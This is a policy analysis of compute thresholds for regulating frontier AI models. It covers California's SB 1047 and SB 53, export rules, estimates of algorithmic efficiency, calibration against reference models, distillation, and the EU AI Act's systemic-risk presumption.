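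The Chamber of Commerce objected that developers were in a "catch-22" because they had to train a model to show that it qualified for the exemption but couldn't train it until it qualified. Under the bill's text, however, a developer without an exemption could still train a model if it first put safeguards in place and there was no unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it could claim the exemption after testing the finished model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) nevertheless repeated the objection in its June analysis and removed the exemption. It added that a bill based on the danger of models above a compute threshold should not fully exempt some of them.

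### From equal performance to a price

On 5 June the California Legislature replaced the equivalence test with a cost threshold. To be covered, a model now had to use more than 10^26 FLOP of computation costing more than $100 million at average cloud prices. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, Wiener was responding to fears that the bill would cover smaller models over time.

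Mowshowitz called this "The Big Flip" because the law would now weaken each year instead of getting stricter. As computation gets cheaper, $100 million buys more of it. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, the price condition required 1.4×10^26 FLOP. If the cost of computation halved, it would require 2.9×10^26. The bill also raised the dollar amount with inflation. Better methods would further increase the capability of models below the threshold.

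The June committee amendments let a new state body revise the compute figure starting in 2027. The committee said the figure might need to fall if models trained with 10^25 FLOP became dangerous, or rise if models trained with 10^26 FLOP proved harmless. But the body could not change the $100 million price condition, so lowering the compute figure would have had no effect while the price condition was stricter. The final text, which the California Legislature passed at the end of August, gave the power to revise the compute figure to the Government Operations Agency, which also could not change the $100 million.

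Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) argues that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since "smaller, specialized models" might be equally dangerous or more so. It also objects that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The June amendment had made the bill more open to the first criticism by removing the equivalence test, which would have covered a smaller model with high general performance. No version of the bill would have covered a small model specialized in virology, because the test measured general performance.

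Newsom then convened a working group on frontier models, according to *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of Wiener's next bill, SB 53. SB 53 became law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP but no equivalence test or cost threshold.

### What the equivalence test would have covered

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a later model, scores 149 on Epoch AI's index, above the whole range of 132 to 146. Its training used an estimated 9.7×10^24 FLOP, so the 10^26 threshold does not cover it. The equivalence test probably would have, if the bill had applied to DeepSeek and a regulator had used that index.

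People already disagreed in early 2024 about whether that counts in the test's favour. Mowshowitz had argued that the only developers of open models who might plausibly have to worry were companies such as Mistral and Meta. The policy analyst Dean Ball replied in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* that open models matching GPT-3.5 were already common and that ones matching GPT-4 would follow. He pointed out that Mistral was a start-up less than a year old, and thought the law should encourage such companies to compete with the largest ones.

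Ball was right about the trend. At Heim and Koessler's prices, renting the chips for V4 Pro's training run would cost about $7 million. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 2024 would fall to 10^24 FLOP in 2026, or about $700,000 of computation. Staff and earlier experiments cost a developer more than the final run. But covering more developers counts against the rule only if their models are harmless. The exemption was meant to separate harmless models from dangerous ones, so a fixed reference is much harder to defend without one.

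### A reference that other developers can move

The US government adopted a moving reference in January 2025 in the AI Diffusion rule, which covered exports of AI technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) describes controls on advanced chips and on the weights (learned parameters) of certain closed models. According to Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs* (2025), a law firm's summary, the controls did not apply to open-weight models, or to closed models "less powerful than the most advanced open-weight models". The government has since rescinded the rule.

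The reason for comparing closed models with open-weight ones is that stopping the export of a closed model achieves little if anyone can download a better one. But the comparison would also have let any company in the world narrow the rule's scope by releasing a stronger open-weight model. More American closed models would then have become free to export, whether or not the open model was safe.

The rule must also specify how to measure "less powerful." If GLM-5.2 were the most advanced open-weight model, a similar rule today could exempt Claude Opus 4.8's weights from export controls if it compared the models on a test of science and mathematics, but not if it compared them on a test of hacking.

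### Why efficiency gains depend on the size of the reference

A regulator that chooses a fixed reference model still has to decide how capable that model should be. This choice affects both where the threshold starts and how fast it falls, because some improvements in method help large models more than small ones.

The classic case is the change from LSTMs to transformers. LSTMs, the older design, read text in order and carry forward a running summary, while transformers can look back at every earlier token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage about as well as transformers did, but their predictions stopped improving after roughly the first hundred tokens, while transformers' predictions kept improving with more context. The gap in overall loss widened as the models grew.

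*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain an earlier estimate that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed key innovations from small models one at a time, which accounted for a gain of less than tenfold, and other innovations reported in the literature added less than another tenfold. They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that loss fell faster with compute for transformers. Extrapolating that difference to large models brought the explained gain to 6,930-fold, most of it from the change to transformers.

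A 6,930-fold gain over eleven years is about 2.2× a year, while the gain at small scale, under 100-fold, is at most 1.5× a year. A regulator that measured progress on small models and applied that rate to a large reference model would lower its threshold too slowly.

The scaling law from the section on loss shows how this happens. Suppose an old method has an exponent of 0.12 and a new one an exponent of 0.15, with the same floor, and the two perform equally well at 10^20 FLOP. To match a reference model that the old method produced with C_R, the new method needs

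C = 10^20 × (C_R / 10^20)^(0.12/0.15).

The exponent on the right is 0.8, so the gain in efficiency grows with the size of the reference.

| Reference model's compute | New threshold | Gain in efficiency | Fall per year if the new method took two years to develop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 2.5×10^22 FLOP | 4× | 2× |
| 10^26 FLOP | 6.3×10^24 FLOP | 16× | 4× |

So the same new method gives two rates of decline, depending on the reference model. If both methods had the same exponent, the gain would be the same for every reference model.

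### How fast later models catch up

Recent estimates of the rate of progress are mostly higher than Gundlach and colleagues', partly because they cover later years and use benchmark scores, which include gains from post-training. The table applies four estimates to a reference model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | Threshold after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, large models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.2× | 2×10^25 FLOP |
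| Ho and colleagues, benchmark scores | 6× | 3×10^24 FLOP |
| Ho's central guess | 10× | 10^24 FLOP |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catching up with earlier models | 60× | 3×10^22 FLOP |

The last estimate compares the first model to reach each level of capability with the later models that reached it using the least compute. The first model is often larger than it needed to be, because its developer was working at the limit of its knowledge. Some of the early fall in compute therefore comes from removing this excess size.

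For example, Meta released Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024. Two months later, Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B, which has the same score on Epoch AI's index and took about a fifth of the compute. If that rate had continued for a year, the compute needed would have fallen more than 10,000-fold, which is absurd. The comparison mainly shows that Alibaba already had a more efficient training recipe, and possibly data closer to the benchmarks. A regulator that named the Llama model as its reference would have seen its threshold fall by four-fifths within two months. If it had named the Qwen model, the threshold would have started at the lower level.

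This initial drop is no reason to avoid an inefficient reference model, since the threshold depends on the reference's capability. But a regulator should not treat the drop as a trend, and it should look for existing models that match the reference with less compute before it announces the first threshold.

### Models that make poor references

Many developers train small models on far more text than is efficient for training, because a small model is cheaper to run. Meta trained Llama 3-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 1,900 per parameter. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", a DeepMind paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, found that the best use of a fixed amount of training compute is about 20 tokens per parameter. By the paper's formula, a model of about 26 billion parameters would reach the same loss as an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, using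 half the compute. If Llama 3-8B were the reference model, the threshold would therefore start at about half of its training compute, even with no improvement in methods.

That threshold would also cover developers who used slightly more than half of Llama 3-8B's compute to train small models the way Meta did, although their models would be weaker than the reference. A regulator could instead compare the reference only with models that cost about the same to run. Comparing it with models of any running cost is better for a law about dangerous capabilities, because a higher running cost would not stop a determined attacker.

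Specialist models also make poor references, except for rules about their specialty, because the threshold depends heavily on what counts as a match. Suppose the reference scores 95 in coding and 30 in both mathematics and biology. With 10^25 FLOP, a new method scores 80 in coding, 70 in mathematics and 40 in biology, and each score rises by 20 points for every tenfold increase in compute. The threshold is 10^23 FLOP if the new model must match the reference on any one test, 2.6×10^24 if its average score must match, and 5.6×10^25 if it must match on every test. The highest threshold is more than 500 times the lowest, compared with 100 times for the balanced reference in the earlier example.

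Whether the developer has disclosed the reference model's training compute matters less, because the formula for T(t) uses the compute of the model that matches the reference, not the reference's own. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be similar in capability to GPT-5, whose training compute OpenAI has not published. A regulator that accepted this as a match could set the threshold at V4 Pro's 9.7×10^24 FLOP or below. It could not work out how much more efficient training had become, because it wouldn't know GPT-5's training compute. And until some model with known compute matched the reference, the regulator would have no threshold. A law that names a closed model should therefore require its developer to report the compute to the regulator in confidence.

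### Matches that depend on the reference's own answers

Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's outputs, can produce a match that takes little compute but would not exist without the reference. For its *DeepSeek-R1* report (2025), DeepSeek gave one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model extensive reinforcement learning and fine-tuned another on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, its much larger reasoning model. On a 2024 mathematics contest, the reinforcement-learning copy scored 47.0 percent, the distilled copy 72.6 percent, and R1 79.8 percent. With R1 as the reference and a ten-point margin on that test, only the distilled copy would match.

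The threshold then depends on which compute the regulator counts. Suppose the reference model took 10^26 FLOP to train and a student model matches it with 3×10^24 FLOP, the same ratio as for DistilBERT.

| What the regulator counts | Student's compute |
|---|---|
| The student's training only | 3×10^24 FLOP |
| Also the teacher's work in writing 100 billion tokens of examples | 3.04×10^24 FLOP |
| Also the teacher's own training | 1.03×10^26 FLOP |

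The second row assumes a teacher with 200 billion active parameters. Generating the examples takes so little compute that counting it makes little difference. Counting the teacher's training compute ensures that distillation from the reference can never lower the threshold.

It is better to exclude models trained on the reference's outputs from calibration and to classify them individually. Including them gives the threshold in the first row, 3×10^24 FLOP. If the reference is available to the public, that is the compute anyone would need to copy its abilities by training on its outputs. But the threshold would also apply to developers who train from scratch, who would get a far weaker model for the same compute.

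A separate compute threshold for fine-tuning would not catch these models. Under the final version of SB 1047, a fine-tuned copy of a covered model counted as a new covered model only if the extra training took at least 3×10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. If DeepSeek's examples averaged 5,000 tokens, training the 32-billion-parameter model on them once would take about 8×10^20 FLOP, nearly 40,000 times less than that threshold. The Assembly committee noticed the same mismatch in June 2024. It cited OpenAI's guidance that 50 to 100 examples are enough to start changing a model's behaviour. The committee put this at roughly 200,000 tokens, compared with a leaked figure of 13 trillion for GPT-4's original training.

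To exclude distilled models, a regulator has to identify them. This is difficult because developers rarely publish their training data. Web text also now includes many AI-written passages, so almost every new model has learned something from earlier ones. The regulator could ask the developer of the model that would set the threshold whether they deliberately trained it on the reference model's outputs, and check the answer against the training records. Only one or two models would need this check at each reset.

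## Whether the design becomes capability-based regulation

To reset its compute threshold, a regulator must be able to tell when a new model matches the reference model. A critic can argue that the design is therefore a capability rule with an unnecessary conversion into FLOP. If a model's training compute and test results lead to the same decision, the compute figure is redundant. If they lead to different decisions, a regulator that cares about capability should follow the test results.

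Some people who distrust the conversion would drop compute and use test scores openly, while others would keep raw compute as a filter and test capability afterwards.

### The case for using test scores openly

The AI researcher Thomas Larsen argued in an Alignment Forum post that effective compute is so ambiguous that it is usually better to discuss benchmark scores directly. He was criticising Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies, which then required new tests after a set increase in effective compute. Anthropic's policy named a kind of measure but did not specify which older methods to compare with, at what model size to compare them, or how to count post-training that leaves the loss unchanged. OpenAI's policy did not define effective compute.

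The size of the model matters, as the change from LSTMs to transformers showed. Larsen points out that if LSTMs stop improving at some size, a transformer that is only slightly better could have a million times the effective compute. For example, suppose the scaling law for loss has an exponent of 0.15, and an old method's largest model has a loss 0.020 above the lowest the method can reach. A new model whose loss is 0.010 lower than that model's has about 100 times the effective compute. One whose loss is 0.018 lower has 4.6 million times, although the two new models' losses differ by only 0.008.

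Larsen would instead run thorough safety tests after, for example, every 5 percent improvement on a simple benchmark. He concedes that benchmarks are easier to game than a count of operations. But effective compute has the same weakness, because a developer could make its model do badly on the chosen benchmark and then claim its effective compute had not grown.

Much of this applies to a threshold tied to a reference model. The regulator has to choose a measure of capability anyway, and converting it to compute adds error. In the earlier example with GPT-4o as the reference, uncertainty about how fast scores rise with compute put the threshold anywhere from 1.9×10^24 to 3.7×10^24 FLOP. A rule that compared scores directly would avoid that error. It would also be easier to debate in public, because a legislator can understand what it means to equal GPT-4o on four named tests but can't tell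 from a figure of 3×10^24 FLOP which tests were chosen.

The objection about old methods is weaker here because a calibrated threshold is the actual compute a current method needs. The regulator never has to work out how large an LSTM would have to be. If the new method's loss is still 0.30 above its own floor, the same 0.008 improvement takes only about 20 percent more compute.

A reader of Larsen's post asked why companies should not just count actual operations. The reply was that two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in capability after a large improvement in methods, and that thresholds should follow risk as closely as possible. But scores can trigger a duty only once there is a model to test. They therefore suit a company deciding when to examine a model it is already training, but not a law that requires precautions before training begins.

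### The case for raw compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler share several of Larsen's doubts about effective compute but reach the opposite conclusion. They compare possible metrics on six features.

| Feature | Training compute | Capability evaluations | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks risk | Crudely | More closely, but imperfectly | As well as the measure behind it |
| Easy to measure | Yes | No | No |
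| Hard to circumvent | Yes | No | Depends on the measure |
| Known before training | Yes | No, only forecasts | No, only forecasts |
| Outsiders can verify it | Yes | With difficulty | With difficulty |
| Tracks the developer's costs | Yes | Largely | Largely |

A compute threshold is hard to circumvent because, with a given method, using less compute produces a weaker model. However, a developer can lower a model's benchmark score without making the model less capable.

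They conclude from this comparison that the cruder a metric is, the lighter and more provisional the duties attached to it should be. A developer whose model crosses a compute threshold should have to notify the regulator, test the model and perhaps take a few precautions. The test results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs, and the developer should be able to drop precautions that prove unnecessary. Other laws filter in the same way. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to decide which online platforms must assess their systemic risks.

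A compute filter need not be exact if later testing corrects its mistakes, but testing can only correct for a threshold that is too low, by exempting harmless models from further duties. If the threshold is too high, a dangerous model may never be tested. As methods improve, a fixed threshold misses dangerous models more often each year. Heim and Koessler accept that regulators should update the threshold, and calibrating it against a reference model is one way to do so. Calibration is therefore compatible with their use of compute as a filter, though it brings back the measurement problems that led them to advise regulators against effective compute.

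Some of those problems have eased since they wrote in 2024. They thought regulators might lack the expertise to test models, but British and American government institutes now compare models regularly. They also thought research might one day turn effective compute into something like GDP per capita for AI, based on a standard basket of benchmarks, and Epoch AI's index resembles that basket. But the timing problem remains, because forecasts of particular abilities are still unreliable.

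### What the compute number does under calibration

The redundancy objection holds only if the regulator has test results for the model in question. Under calibration it usually has none, because it tests only the reference model and a few others. A developer also has to know before training starts whether it must protect the model's weights from theft during the run, and at that point there is no model to test.

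To see where this reply holds, suppose the best method the regulator knows needs 2×10^24 FLOP to match the reference model. The threshold is then 2×10^24 FLOP.

| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | The best known | Needs 5 times as much compute | Secret, needs a fifth as much |
| Training compute | 3×10^24 FLOP | 4×10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Does the model match the reference? | Yes | No | Yes |
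| Calibration only | Covered from the start | Covered from the start | Exempt |
| Classification only | Covered after a test | Exempt after a test | Covered after a test |
| Calibration, with tests in disputed cases | Covered from the start | Covered until a test exempts it | Covered after a test |

The compute threshold classifies A correctly months before any test could, but it misclassifies B and C. A legislature can correct both mistakes by letting B contest its status with test results and letting the regulator designate C's model individually. The disputed cases then depend on capability, so the critics are right about those. The threshold still determines who must act before there are any results. It can also determine who bears the burden of proof, which can settle a case when scores are close. B would have to show that its model falls short of the reference, while the regulator would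 have to show that C's model matches it.

C also shows a gap in the reply. To reset the threshold, the regulator must find the model that matches the reference with the least compute. That model will often be below the current threshold, so its developer doesn't have to report anything. The regulator can test the model and estimate its compute if C releases the weights and describes the training data, but if C keeps both secret, the threshold stays too high. Even calibration therefore requires some capability-based oversight, because the regulator needs the power to demand compute figures, and sometimes access, from developers who are not covered, at least when their models do well on public tests.

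Heim and Koessler worry that publishing effective-compute figures could expose a company's technical progress and intensify competition. Publishing a calibrated threshold could do the same. If it fell from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP, C's rivals would learn that someone had matched the reference with a tenth of the compute. The regulator could round the number or delay publishing it, but either would make the threshold less accurate.

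The difference between calibration and classification shrinks when methods improve faster. The table uses three of the earlier estimates of progress and assumes that the threshold is exactly right on the day of each reset.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Error after six months | Longest interval that keeps the error below 1.5× |
|---|---|---|
| 6× | 2.4× | 2.7 months |
| 10× | 3.2× | 2.1 months |
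| 60× | 7.7× | 1.2 months |

At the fastest rate, a regulator that wanted this accuracy would have to test promising new models almost continuously, and calibration would save it little work. Developers would also have less certainty because the threshold could change several times during one training run, so the law should apply the threshold in force on the day the run starts. At the central rate, a regulator that can accept a threefold error would need to reset the threshold only twice a year.

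The reply fails under classification, where a match with the reference model decides whether a particular model is covered. The rule is then capability-based regulation, even if compute determines which models have to take the test. It may still be a good rule, but its supporters can't claim it has the certainty of a compute threshold. The tests have to be reliable enough to decide each developer's legal duties.

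### The EU AI Act as a mixed design

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) says the Act regulates general-purpose models "according to their capabilities". Under Article 51, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Article 51 also presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities, so the threshold is only evidence of capability.

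The European Commission can also designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. In answers to questions about AI agents, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act is in effect a matching rule whose reference changes as more advanced models are released, but it doesn't specify how to measure capabilities or how close a model must come to count as a match. On Epoch AI's index, the highest score as of November 2026 was 174, for Claude Fable 5.2, while GPT-6 Astra scored 166. Whether GPT-6 Astra matches "the most advanced" models depends on how many models that group includes.

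Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate its compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and explain how it calculated the figure. It may argue at the same time that the model will not have high-impact capabilities. The Commission accepts benchmark results as evidence, including forecasts based on scaling analyses, and strongly advises developers to add details such as the model's design, training data and expected tools.

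The developer has the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a developer at 1.1×10^25 FLOP should have an easier case than one at 10^26. Safeguards do not count, because a model that needs them still poses the risk. The developer's duties continue until the Commission tells it that its arguments have been accepted. After that, the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

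Llama 3.1-405B and DeepSeek V4 Pro show why the Act needs these exceptions. Training the Llama model took almost four times the threshold compute, while training DeepSeek's took slightly less than the threshold, yet DeepSeek's scores 20 points higher on Epoch AI's index. If developers released new models with these figures today, the presumption would cover only the weaker one, and its developer could rebut the presumption with benchmark results. The Commission could designate the stronger model, though it scores 25 points below the record and might not count as one of the most advanced models either.

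The Commission partly avoids the timing problem by accepting forecasts, since a developer can get an answer before its model is finished. But the developer has an interest in forecasting low scores. The duty to notify the Commission again gives some protection, because the Commission could review an exemption based on a forecast if the finished model scored much higher than forecast.

The guidelines also limit which reference model the Commission could use. They state that the level that counts as high-impact capabilities is not fixed and will change as capabilities increase. Heim and Koessler had already read the definition this way, arguing that the drafters would otherwise have specified a date. Tying the 10^25 figure permanently to a model from 2024 would conflict with the Commission's interpretation, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

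### Calls to change the European threshold

When the Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter issued a statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. To keep the duties limited to the most advanced models, they asked the Commission to consider updating the 10^25 figure, creating a fast way to contest the presumption, exploring thresholds based on other factors such as capability, and enforcing the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. The last three would make capability matter more in deciding which models the duties cover.

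Others mainly wanted a higher threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed for one to reduce the burden on local companies. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, supports using compute for now but calls for a capability-based alternative. It argues against relying fully on benchmarks because they saturate and go out of use too quickly to give legal certainty. For the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* adjusting the compute threshold through regular reviews by regulators and expert groups.

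In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year and gave criteria for systemic risk a lower priority, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April it still had not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The Council and Parliament amended other parts of the Act in May, but the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP. Holistic AI's copy of Article 51 from November 2026 describes the text as unchanged since its adoption.

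But the Commission can now test models itself. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request access to a model for evaluations, fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn. Staffing may limit testing more than legal powers do. The Code's safety chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, but Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the evaluation unit had 36 in July 2026. A team of that size could probably test the few models needed for calibration, but it would struggle to classify every model by its own tests.

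### A threshold tied to the largest training run

A regulator could avoid measuring capability by tying the threshold to the largest training run so far. Heim and Koessler mention setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. The threshold would then rise automatically as developers used more compute.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models such a rule would cover. They projected the total compute available for AI, estimated the share that would go to training models for release, and divided that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

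| Threshold | Median forecast | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 165 models by the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 81 models by the end of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| A tenth of the largest run | 14 to 16 new models a year | 6 to 35 a year |

The totals for the fixed thresholds are cumulative, while the last row is yearly. From 2025 to 2028, about 60 models in total would be within a factor of ten of the largest run, which is still far fewer than 165. The yearly number hardly grows.

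The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest training run stays steady as total compute grows, because it depends on how developers divide their compute rather than on how much they have. Suppose the largest run takes 15 percent of all training compute in a year, and all the runs within a factor of ten of it, including the largest, take 90 percent. Together these runs use six times as much compute as the largest one. If they average 40 percent of its size, there are 15 of them, whether the year's total is 10^27 or 10^29 FLOP. If the market became less concentrated and the largest run took only 5 percent of the total, the same calculation would give 45 models.

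The forecasts for fixed thresholds may be too high. Kumar and Manning counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, but Epoch AI's figures for May 2026, reported by CSIS, add up to about 18. A cumulative count cannot fall, so the two counts must use different rules or different estimates of undisclosed compute. Kumar and Manning also note that their forecasts include models that may never be sold in Europe, but leave out versions that other companies modify, which the law may cover.

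A steady caseload helps a small regulator, but a threshold of this kind doesn't account for better methods. Once anyone trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10^26. It would then exempt most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A single wasteful run would raise the threshold as much as a successful one. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, which the developer may not publish.

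For the EU, a threshold tied to the largest training run could work if the Commission also designated efficient models individually. Both parts would fit the Act's moving definition, and the Commission would have to test only the strongest models below the threshold. Like any moving reference, the combination is less suited to a law aimed at a particular harm.

### How American laws define coverage

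California's SB 53 and New York's largely similar RAISE Act cover models based on compute alone, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53 then reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Capability is considered only after that, when those developers have to publish how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. This order is close to the one Heim and Koessler recommend. In Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would also start with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

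These definitions exclude a model that reaches the frontier with less compute, however capable it is. SB 1047's equivalence test would have covered some such models. President Biden's executive order partly addressed the problem for specialised models by setting a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether this lower threshold made sense. Researchers know less about how capability grows with compute in biological models, and these models generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to be useful could cover many developers.

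California could adopt calibration without changing the form of its law. The Department of Technology already has to recommend updates to the definition each year, and it could base its recommendation on the compute now needed to match a reference model. The legislature would then decide whether to adopt the new number, and developers would still only have to count operations. But if methods improve tenfold a year, the threshold would be ten times too high by the next yearly reset, even if the legislature acted at once.
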